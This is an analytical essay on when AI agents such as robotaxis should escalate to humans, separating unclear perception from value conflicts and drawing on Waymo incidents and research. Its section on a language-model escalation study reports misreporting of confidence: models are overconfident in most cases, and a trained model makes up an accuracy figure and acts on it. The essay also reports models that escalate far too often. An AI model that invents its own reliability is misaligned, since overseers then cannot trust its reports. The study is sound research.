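Most of this debate concerns people deciding how to live, for whom making up their own minds may be an ideal. The car decides on behalf of a company and its passengers, and nobody needs its actions to have moral worth. When an agent acting for a principal settles a question that is the principal's to answer, it takes that decision away from them.

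McGrath's doubt about identifying experts also matters less here. When the operator has authority over the ranking, the car has to verify that the answer comes from the operator, but it doesn't have to verify that the operator is wise.

Hills's point about understanding does apply here. An operator who says only "cross" settles what the car should do about one truck. If the operator adds "because the truck has broken down and you can see that the lane is empty", the car can apply the same reasoning to a broken-down bus, and it has a reason to wait behind a truck that has merely stopped at a light. An agent should therefore ask for the reason along with the ruling.

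Sliwa's limit also applies if the car treats the person it asks as an expert on values. Reasonable people disagree about solid lines, so the answer may depend on which assistant is free, however thoughtful that assistant is. If the operator has authorized the assistant to decide, the decision can bind the car despite the controversy, but that authority doesn't make it better evidence of what is right.

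Her point about bias applies to the operator. A company that saves money when its cars move faster is poorly placed to judge whether speed should matter more than obeying a traffic law, just as the couple were when judging who should pay for their wedding. This is a reason for a regulator to set limits on the company's choice.

Sliwa also describes a woman who asks her mother about every hard moral choice so that she can blame her mother when it goes badly. An operator could use remote assistants in the same way, and its records would look like those of an operator that consulted them carefully.

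### Delegating one decision or all of them

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Daniel Herrmann and colleagues give a formal account of when a human principal should let an AI system decide. In their account, the answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, the range of decisions and actions open to it.

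Suppose first that the principal and the system have the same values and face the same decisions. The principal should then be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she *totally trusts* the system's beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too. For example, if she learns that the system expects a delay of at least four minutes, she must also expect at least four minutes.

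If the principal's values and the system's may differ, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another, knowing the system's beliefs and values, the system must prefer it too. The condition is this strict because "every decision" includes the ones where they disagree. If she would wait behind the truck and the system would cross, she should keep the choice between waiting and crossing.

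Delegating within a limited context requires much less. In one example, the principal gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will be able to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The system's probability of rain is always either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is sure that it will rain if that probability is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4. At 45 cents, she would buy the bet herself and expect to gain 5 cents. The system would buy it only when rain is coming, so if she delegates, she expects to gain 27.5 cents. At 90 cents, the system never buys, although she would want to if she knew its probability was 0.6. She still loses nothing by delegating, because without that information she wouldn't buy the bet either.

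The same holds when values differ. A principal who holds weighting A can let a car that uses weighting B handle shapes on the road, since the car would stop for a person under either weighting, but she should not let it handle stalled trucks.

In another of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains -$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box before deciding whether to open it. If he opens it only after ruling out the -$400, Alice gains about $29 on average, so she should hire him for any fee below that, even though he would like to be paid more. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50, give Bob a different attitude to risk and conclude that she should still delegate. That seems to be a mistake, because at $50 she would lose money on average however well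 he used what he learned.

Greater reach can also make up for imperfect alignment. In another example, Alice decides whether to open each of three boxes, and Bob decides about the same three and two better ones. They share the same beliefs and values, but her average gain is about 0.67 per box and his is 1.9. Reach can also count against delegation if it exposes the system to worse decisions than the principal would have faced.

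All of these results concern a human principal who delegates decisions to an AI system. She judges the outcome by her own values, so a difference in values is a reason not to delegate. When the car hands a question to a person, the main difference is that the outcome is judged by the operator's values rather than by the car's own scores, which are only supposed to represent those values. If the car and the operator rank speed and legality differently, the car's scores are wrong, and the difference is a reason to defer.

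A car that applied the theorem with its own scores as the standard would fail to defer exactly when the operator most needs it to. Suppose the car treats weighting B as certainly correct, but the operator holds A. Deferring leads to waiting, which scores 4 under B, while crossing scores 8.7. By the car's own calculation, asking loses 4.7 points, so it won't ask. Uncertainty about what the operator wants removes this obstacle, as in the off-switch game.

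The original analysis applies again when the person who answers is not the principal. A remote assistant may misread the picture, and may also have different priorities, such as clearing a queue before the end of a shift. The operator therefore has to consider both the assistant's accuracy and their values before letting them make decisions about trucks. For a single question of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a school bus, the assistant only has to be more accurate than the car.

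Deferring to an assistant also changes which actions are possible. The assistant may be able to phone the police or send a tow truck, which the car can't do, but cannot brake within a tenth of a second.

The framework compares only expected results, so it doesn't consider who has the authority to decide. A car could correctly calculate that it would make better decisions about solid lines than its operator would, and still have no right to make those decisions.

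### What a majority shows

An operator who doubts one reviewer can ask three and go with the majority. If each is right 80% of the time about whether the shape is a person, and their errors are independent, then all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five reviewers. This is an instance of the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

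The theorem requires each reviewer to be right more than half the time, since a majority of three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time. It also requires their errors to be independent, which is unlikely if they all look at the same dark picture. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the picture misleads everyone, and that otherwise each reviewer is right eight times in nine. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is now right only 86.9% of the time. Adding reviewers cannot raise that above 90%, so a second camera angle may help more than a fourth reviewer.

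Now suppose that 80% of the operator's reviewers think the car should cross behind the truck, and the operator picks three at random. A majority of the three will say "cross" 89.6% of the time. The arithmetic is the same, but the result is now the chance that the panel matches the majority of the pool. If only 55% of the pool favours crossing, that chance falls to 57%. Asking more reviewers gives a better estimate of how much support crossing has in the pool.

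Support is the same as accuracy only if there is a correct ranking and people tend to find it independently. Someone who believes in moral facts can accept the first condition. The second is harder to establish, because people who grew up in the same country and drive on the same roads may make the same mistakes, and there is no agreed answer to check them against.

Support may matter for other reasons. If the voters are the people whose preferences are at stake, the count measures what they want. If the law gives a council the right to decide by majority, the vote settles the matter even if the council is unwise. In both cases it matters who votes, because a panel of passengers may answer differently from a panel of cyclists. A lone dissenter on the shape has probably made a mistake, but a dissenter on the truck may have made none and may simply have to live with a decision they oppose.

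### Votes that bundle facts with values

Suppose the truck partly hides the oncoming lane, and everyone agrees that the car should cross only if the lane is empty and only if getting past matters more than obeying the solid line. Three reviewers vote.

| | Is the lane empty? | Does getting past matter more? | Should the car cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
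| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for crossing and still rejects crossing. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the operator asks only the last question, the car waits, and someone reading the record may conclude that most reviewers rank not crossing the line above getting past, when two of the three rank it below.

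Separating the questions removes the inconsistency here. If a better view shows that the lane is empty, Reviewer 3 switches to crossing, and the majority then favours it. The operator can also ask different people about the ranking.

Votes on values alone can also be inconsistent. Suppose one reviewer prefers waiting, then straddling the line, then crossing. Another prefers straddling, then crossing, then waiting. A third prefers crossing, then waiting, then straddling. Majorities then prefer waiting to straddling, straddling to crossing, and crossing to waiting. No additional fact about the road will break this cycle, so the outcome depends on the voting procedure, and someone needs the authority to choose that procedure.

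### When the question is political

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that designers often treat such questions as if they already had answers to discover. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where an agent has to learn unknown features of its environment to behave optimally, from *normative indeterminacy*, where there is no existing standard or consensus to learn. Observing people's choices may help with normative uncertainty, but it can't supply a missing consensus.

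Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from Ruth Chang, who developed it for a single person choosing between options on a par. In a group, people with different interests and unequal power have to weigh the options, which makes the choice political. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want designers to create channels for the people affected to object to the system's goals as well as report its faults. They see deliberation as the goal of AI safety, not only a way to achieve it.

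Dobbe and colleagues argue that designers can close off a debate long before anyone votes by choosing what the system represents. For instance, if a car's software doesn't detect hazard lights, residents can't choose a rule that lets it cross only when the truck has them on. Dobbe and colleagues also insist that people need *voice*, a way to change the system, and *exit*, a way to leave it. Voice matters more for a cyclist than for a passenger, because the passenger can take another taxi while the cyclist on the same road has no comparable way out.

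None of this helps with the shape, because public discussion can't reveal whether a person is behind a box. For the truck, the main difficulty is that the car has to do something today. If a city spends a year discussing solid lines while cars wait behind every truck, it has applied weighting A for that year without choosing it.

Dobbe and colleagues partly allow for this. They hold that designers must resolve in advance any indeterminacy that would prevent the system from working, and leave the rest for the people affected to evaluate. If those people can't agree and the objections persist, designers should keep open the option of not building the system. Cars that get stuck behind trucks arguably don't work, so someone has to set a rule before they go on the road. But the framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues don't specify who should choose that rule while people still disagree.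 They also report no trial showing that deliberation would bring people closer to agreement.

A body with legitimate authority could set an interim rule, open to challenge and revision, so that the cars can operate while the debate continues. The need to act justifies such a rule only for as long as the debate reasonably takes. That need is a poor excuse for an operator that foresaw the conflict before launch and consulted nobody, or that still uses the interim rule five years later.

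## What an escalation policy should do in each case

An *escalation policy* is an operator's standing instructions for when and how its agents ask people for help. Even an operator with a rule on solid lines needs one, because its cars will meet conflicts that the rule doesn't cover and objects they can't identify. The operator has six choices to make, and each has a different right answer for the shape on the road than for the stalled truck.

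| | Perceptual uncertainty: the shape | Value conflict: the truck |
|---|---|---|
| First step before asking | Look again, if another look could change the action | Search for a rule on file, a legal exception or an option that every acceptable weighting favours |
| Whom to ask | Someone who can see the scene and rarely misreads such pictures | Someone with authority over the ranking |
| What the message contains | The clearest images and one question about them | The settled facts and what each option gives up |
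| Holding action | Whatever does least harm if the worst possibility is true | An option both sides accept or, failing that, one that is easy to reverse, with a time limit |
| What to learn from the answer | What is in this scene, plus a labelled image for training | A rule for similar cases, with the reason for it |
| How to manage the load | Staff for sudden peaks, and answer the most harmful delays first | Get rulings before the cars need them |

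### Before asking, and whom to ask

The car should roll closer to the shape or try another sensor before it asks a human, provided this is quick and could bring the chance that the shape is a person below 1%. When it is behind the truck, it should instead check for an existing ruling, a legal exception or a side street, which a computer can do in seconds.

A remote assistant can answer the question about the shape. For the truck, an assistant can pass on a ruling the operator has already made, but should not make a new one without authority.

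Waymo's most experienced remote assistants belong to a US-based Event Response Team that deals with collisions, towing and the police, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). This sorts cases by what has happened rather than why the car needs help. A car at a police cordon may be unable to read an officer's gesture, or it may read the gesture correctly but find that obeying it would block an ambulance. Both cases could go to the same team, but the team would need different information in each.

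### What the message should contain

*The Clinician's Veto* includes a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines, three quarters of them physicians. They imagined that an AI agent had escalated a prescription to them because its confidence was low, and said what the screen should show. In one scenario, several drugs were clinically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the agent's training data contained few patients like the one being treated. The table gives the two most relevant answers.

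| | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, each with a confidence value | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The 130 clinicians in this comparison answered about both scenarios, and the difference between the two columns is too large to attribute to chance. In a separate question, 59.8% said the two situations call for fundamentally different approaches, while 22.7% would review both the same way.

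The case for hiding the recommendation is weaker than the case for showing options. Even for the unfamiliar patient, fewer than half of the clinicians wanted no recommendation, and some wrote that they would like both screens. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. They judged imagined screens, so their answers don't show that either screen leads to better prescriptions. The scenarios also stated why the agent was unsure, which a real system would have to identify.

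The survey is direct evidence about two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. In both scenarios the agent doesn't know which drug is best, either because the evidence is balanced or because the model has learned too little about such patients. Neither scenario mentions conflicting goals, so the survey applies to the truck only by analogy. It suggests that people who receive escalated cases may want different information when the agent has a different reason for hesitating. Some clinicians may have taken "clinically defensible" to mean that the drugs suit patients with different priorities, such as a longer life or fewer side effects, but their answers can't be separated from those of clinicians who were thinking only of the evidence.

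The screen that most clinicians preferred for the ambiguous case would mislead an operator about the truck. "Cross 55%, wait 45%" looks like an estimate of how likely each action is to be right, but the car has no evidence about that. A better message would be: "The truck has broken down and the oncoming lane is empty. Waiting will take about 15 minutes. Crossing takes ten seconds but breaks the rule on solid lines. What should our cars do in this situation?" The operator can then see the downside of each option and which facts the ruling depends on.

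The message about the shape can be much shorter: "Is there a person in or behind this object?" The assistant should be able to answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Without "can't tell", an assistant looking at a dark picture has to guess, and the car will treat the guess like any other answer.

The clinicians also considered who should set the confidence level below which an agent escalates. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose organisations such as regulators and independent clinical boards, though none of these had a majority on its own. The clinicians' reluctance to leave the decision to the company makes sense, because setting the threshold requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be.

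Escalating a case also shifts some of the blame to the person who reviews it. The clinicians held the reviewing clinician slightly more responsible for a bad outcome when the agent had reported low rather than high confidence, a difference of 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. An assistant who replies "cross" to a vague request for advice may be blamed for a ranking that was not theirs to choose.

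### A wrong answer about a school bus

A Waymo car in Austin passed a loading school bus on January 12, 2026, after sending a factual question to a person and getting the wrong answer. According to NTSB investigators, the morning was clear and dry, and the bus was on the far side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it, and a fourth drove by while the Waymo waited for a reply.

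The Waymo had sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo then passed the bus, as did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

The prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. Two separate questions would have shown which fact the assistant got wrong, and might have led the assistant to look at the signals more carefully.

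When an assistant answers a factual question, the car should also weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car is 90% sure that a school bus is loading, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time.

1. The chance that the bus is loading and the assistant wrongly says "No" is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
2. The chance that the bus is not loading and the assistant rightly says "No" is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.
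3. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%.

The car should stay where it is and ask someone else. With the shape, which had only a 5% chance of being a person, a "No" from the same assistant lowers that chance to about 0.3%, and the car can drive on. An equally reliable reply can therefore be enough in one case and not in another. (NTSB has not reported how confident the Austin car was before it asked.)

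The car should not average a ruling on solid lines with its own opinion of how much speed matters relative to legality.

Instead of asking, the Austin car could also have watched the bus until the stop arms folded in. It had already stopped, as Texas law required.

A single incident can't establish how often assistants make mistakes, and the public has no reliable way to find out. When Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistants, none disclosed how often the assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

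Talk 1370, an Austin radio station, reported that NTSB had added a similar incident from March 25 to its inquiry. The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened its own query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the school-bus violations had come after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and the regulator is examining what caused them and whether the fix was adequate.

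### What the car does while it waits

Designers often treat stopping as the safe default. When a self-driving system can't safely continue, it should reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, which is usually a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused new problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Because the incidents come from news reports and public records, they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

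Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then got in and drove it to a parking garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes, which is a long time for someone with a gunshot wound.

Stopping for the shape scored -10 in the original example because the delay was short and hurt nobody. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind the car, and each minute it is delayed loses 100 points. Waiting one minute for an answer is now worse than driving on, which has an expected value of -50. But few people would want the car to drive over something that has a one in twenty chance of being a person. The calculation goes wrong because it includes only two actions, when the car may also be able to reverse or pull onto the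 shoulder. The operator should therefore consider what is behind the car as well as what is in front of it when choosing a holding action.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard. Smith argues that if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably isn't "level 4", the industry's category for cars that can deal with their own failures.

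When the car stops for the shape in ordinary traffic, it does what every acceptable weighting favours until it knows more. Behind the truck, the acceptable weightings disagree about whether to wait or cross. While the car waits for a ruling, someone who holds weighting B loses 4.7 points at every truck and someone who holds A loses nothing. If the cars crossed in the meantime, the holder of A would lose 2.4 points each time and the holder of B nothing. The two losses are on different scales, but either way only one side loses, and the other has no reason to hurry. For example, a company whose cars cross while a regulator deliberates has no reason to want a short consultation.

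The usual argument for waiting is that the car can still cross later but can't undo a crossing. That is a good reason to wait a minute or two, but it gets weaker as time passes, because the passenger can't get a lost half hour back either.

If both weightings favour a side street, the car should take it. Otherwise the operator should put a time limit on the holding action and decide what happens when it runs out. For example, the car might turn around after five minutes while the question goes to someone more senior.

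The operator should also record the wait as a holding action. Engineers may later use the fleet's logs to train its driving software, and thousands of unlabelled waits would look like decisions to put legality first. The software would then learn weighting A although nobody had chosen it.

### One scene or a standing rule

An assistant's reply about the shape may not hold even for the same box a minute later, because someone may have stepped behind it.

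A ruling on the truck can cover every similar truck, and the operator can get it months in advance by showing photographs or a simulation to the people entitled to decide. They then have time to consult a lawyer and debate the question, which they wouldn't have while a passenger was waiting behind a truck.

Waymo's response to an earlier set of school-bus incidents shows the reach and risks of such a rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes a feature that keeps the company's cars from impeding priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a loading school bus as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on to clear the road.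 Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Although the mistake started with a prediction, Waymo's remedy was to change a priority. In November 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. No person had to decide which mattered more at each bus.

A bad rule is more dangerous than a bad reply because it affects more vehicles. The wrong "No" in January sent one car past a bus, but the wrong priority was in the software of more than 3,000 vehicles. An operator should check a standing rule much more carefully than a single answer. The feature had been in the software for some time but caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. A rule that works with one perception system can fail with the next, so the operator needs to retest its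 rules whenever that system changes.

A ranking also depends on correct facts. A rule to stay still for a school bus with active signals doesn't help if the car accepts an assistant's answer that wrongly says there isn't one. The January incident happened about two months after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Investigators will have to determine whether such an error explains it.

A usable ruling on the truck would include the conditions under which it applies, such as a broken-down vehicle and a clear view of the oncoming lane, the reason for it, and a date for reviewing it. A car that meets a truck outside those conditions should escalate again instead of extending the ruling to cover the new case.

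### When requests outrun the staff

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals sent confirmation requests faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the area, so SFCTA's figure seems to count stops rather than cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also counted at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

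The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one wait on hold lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith speculated that the industry's systems for sorting and queuing requests may be part of the problem, since a bad system can worsen delays from a staff shortage. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might have left cars stuck behind one that was still waiting.

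A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten assistants each handle one request a minute and twelve requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 requests are waiting and the next one will wait 12 minutes. If the operator could prevent one request in five, only 9.6 would arrive each minute, and the backlog would stop growing.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. One person can confirm for hundreds of cars that the power is out in a district, so a single factual answer can sometimes cover many scenes if they have a common cause. Each intersection still has to be checked at the time to see whether it is clear. The remedy also means fewer confirmations, which gives people fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

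The published accounts don't break the requests down by type. Some cars may have been unable to detect whether an intersection was clear, and others may have needed a decision about how much risk to take in heavy traffic. The blackout is good evidence that requests can exceed the available staff, but it doesn't show that separate queues would have helped.

Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a triage-type system to prioritise operational problems. A sensible system would rank cases by how much harm another minute of waiting would do, not by how unsure the car is. A car that is 90% confident but standing in front of a fire station should get an answer at once, ahead of a car that is only 60% confident but parked at the kerb.

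### One queue or two

An operator may reasonably object that one queue is simpler than two. With one queue, no one has to diagnose each case first, and a shared pool of staff copes better with uneven demand. Suppose two assistants each take a minute per request on average, and 0.8 requests a minute arrive for each of them. Under standard queueing assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, requests wait an average of 4 minutes if each assistant has a separate queue, and about 1.8 minutes if they share one.

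Separate queues for perceptual uncertainty and value conflict help only if the gains from correctly routed cases outweigh the losses from misrouted ones. Suppose each case is scored on staff time, delay and mistakes, with lower scores being better. A case scores 5 in a single queue. With two queues, it scores 3 if it reaches the right desk and 11 if it reaches the wrong one. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the average score is 3*p* + 11(1 − *p*), or 11 − 8*p*, which is below 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. At 90% accuracy, the average is 3.8, and at 60% it is 6.2.

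The operator doesn't have to treat every case alike, though. Suppose the diagnosis is 95% reliable in 60 cases out of 100 and 60% reliable in the other 40.

| | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| One general queue for everything | 5.00 |
| Two separate queues for everything | 4.52 |
| Separate queues for the 60 clear cases, a general queue for the other 40 | 4.04 |

This is Chow's rule applied to the choice of desk. It works only if the operator knows which diagnoses are reliable and the saving is large enough to justify running a third queue.

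High overall accuracy can also hide a serious fault. If nine cases in ten are perceptual, software that labels every case perceptual is right 90% of the time and passes the 75% threshold, but it sends every value conflict to someone with no authority to settle it. The operator therefore has to measure accuracy separately for each kind of case.

The two kinds of misrouting also do different damage. A policy office that receives a dark picture may take hours to reply, and everyone will notice the delay. An image desk that receives a question about solid lines may reply "cross" within seconds. The quick reply looks harmless in the records, so the operator may underestimate the damage done when an assistant sets policy by accident.

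The same assistants can handle both kinds of case if each message arrives on the right form. The form for the shape should contain a picture and a question, and the form for the truck should contain the settled facts and any existing ruling. An assistant who receives the wrong form can switch to the other one without sending the case elsewhere. If that reduces the loss from a wrong diagnosis from 11 points to 6, and the loss from a right one stays at 3, using two forms is better than sending a single vague message whenever the diagnosis is right more than a third of the time.

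## How people and AI models behave in each case

An escalation policy can sort requests by type only if people and AI models defer in the right cases and can report why. Psychologists have studied what makes people put off a choice, and computer scientists have started to test when AI models defer to a person.

### People who put off a choice

In classical decision theory, a person should keep looking for options only if the search is worth more than the best option already available. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) proposed that people also put off choosing when each option is better in a different way. Shafir (2003) describes one of their experiments in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*. Subjects read a list of 12 gambles and were then offered two of them. They could choose one, or pay $1 to add a third picked at random from the list. They played their chosen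 gamble for real money.

| | First gamble | Second gamble | How often subjects paid for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is better in one way | 65% chance of $15 | 30% chance of $35 | 64% |
| One is plainly better | 65% chance of $15 | 65% chance of $14 | 40% |

Both groups could choose the 65% chance of $15, so people who only wanted the most valuable gamble had no more reason to search for another option in the first row than in the second. Both groups also knew all the odds and prizes, so the first row is more like the case of the stalled truck than that of the unclear shape. The subjects who paid were looking for another option, as a car behind the truck might look for a side street.

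In another experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 for filling out a questionnaire. Half could swap the money for a metal pen, and the other half could swap it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones. Each prize normally cost over $2. Adding the second prize raised the share of students who stayed with the default and kept the money from 25% to 53%. If remote assistants react the same way, they will leave cars waiting behind trucks more often than their own priorities would suggest.

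*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, that cast doubt on whether this effect can be reproduced. An operator should therefore not use the 64% to predict how often its staff will pass a hard question to someone else.

Whether people defer may depend more on how important a decision seems than on why it is difficult. In the seven experiments of *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting had no material benefit and cost them money. This held whether or not the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly the best. An assistant might therefore consult a supervisor about a shape that could be a person, because a life is at stake, but settle the question of the solid line alone because it seems trivial. The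 supervisor may be no better at reading the picture, and the question of the solid line is the one that needs someone with more authority.

### What a coin flip means

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 62 people answered 15 such questions and could choose to flip a coin, while another 60 had to pick a patient.

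| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Coin flip not allowed | 751 | 149 | – |

When people could flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, they did so in 30% of their answers. A researcher estimating their preferences might discard the flips or split each one evenly between the two patients. Discarding them gives the more popular patient 89% of the vote, and splitting them gives 77%. People who had to choose gave that patient 83%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods on statistical grounds.

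If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have been choices for the more popular patient if the coin had not been available. Many of the people who flipped therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but preferred not to choose. An operator who lets reviewers of the truck recording answer "can't decide" should ask them why, because it isn't safe to drop those answers or to split them evenly.

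In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues looked for the reason. They gave 132 people 40 pairs of patients each, let them flip a coin instead of choosing, and excluded the 26 who never did. For each of the other 106 people, they fitted several mathematical rules to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half.

| The person flips a coin when... | People whose answers this rule fitted best |
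|---|---|
| the patients are about equally deserving | 29 |
| both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| one patient is much more deserving | 11 |
| both patients have weak claims | 8 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network, which gives no reason for its predictions, fitted another 30 people best, and two simple baselines fitted the remaining six.

Conflict may still explain some indecision, despite the poor result in the last row. The rule in that row also has to predict whom a person picks, using only the feature on which each patient compares worst. Even among the people who could not flip a coin, it fit best for only 2 out of 132, so it may have failed because it predicts choices poorly, whatever makes people hesitate. The first row can also include conflict, since two patients may come out about equal because one is younger and the other has more children.

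No participant in either study lacked a fact that the researchers had promised them, and flipping a coin doesn't let someone else decide. The results show that people refuse to choose for several reasons, but not whether they would treat a missing fact differently.

### When language models hand a decision back

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when language models hand over a decision, using records of what people had decided. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of questions, about moral dilemmas, served as a check.

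Each test had two turns:

1. The model read a case and made a prediction. In most tests it also received a hint about how accurate a simple rule was for such cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.
2. The model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the hint to vary how accurate a model had reason to think it was. All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they started from very different levels. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results on the four everyday tasks and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

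OpenAI's GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting at 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B switched at 56%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B at 81%. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, the calculated switch point was over 100%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so their escalation rate never fell to one half, and they would usually escalate even if given a hint that they were certain to be right. Neither size nor developer predicted where a model would switch.

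The companies behind several of these models have since released stronger ones, so the individual figures are of limited use. The lack of a pattern still matters, because an operator who replaces one model with another can't assume the new one will escalate as often as the old one.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated how accurate the models believed they were. They removed the hint, recorded how often each model escalated, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and case type. A model's estimated belief could be close to its true accuracy on average but far off for particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's averaged 80%, compared with a true accuracy of 78%, but was 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

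This method infers a model's confidence from how its escalation rate changes when the hint is removed, without asking the model how sure it is. It assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's confidence. But a hint that gives the accuracy as 91% also reminds the model that 9% of predictions are wrong. A model that escalates less without this reminder would count as overconfident, regardless of how sure it would have said it was.

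### Telling a model what mistakes cost

A model can't choose a sensible threshold for escalating unless it knows how bad a mistake is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. By Chow's rule, the models should then escalate when their accuracy is below 75%. The researchers also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

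| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as asking had almost no effect until the model could also reason about it. The first and third rows aren't really failures, because the models in those tests weren't given this information. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250.

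Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the hint and multiply the chance of an error by its penalty. If the hint gives an accuracy of 80% and the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking, acting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Asking has a penalty of 1, so the model should act. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

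Without the hint, the trained model's score fell to about 84%. Training had taught it to use a probability of being right but not to estimate one, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, put that into the formula, and did the arithmetic correctly. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

An engineer could supply that probability for the shape on the road by testing the car's perception. There may be no correct answer about the truck for the model to be 80% sure of, and a model trained this way might make up a probability and act on it.

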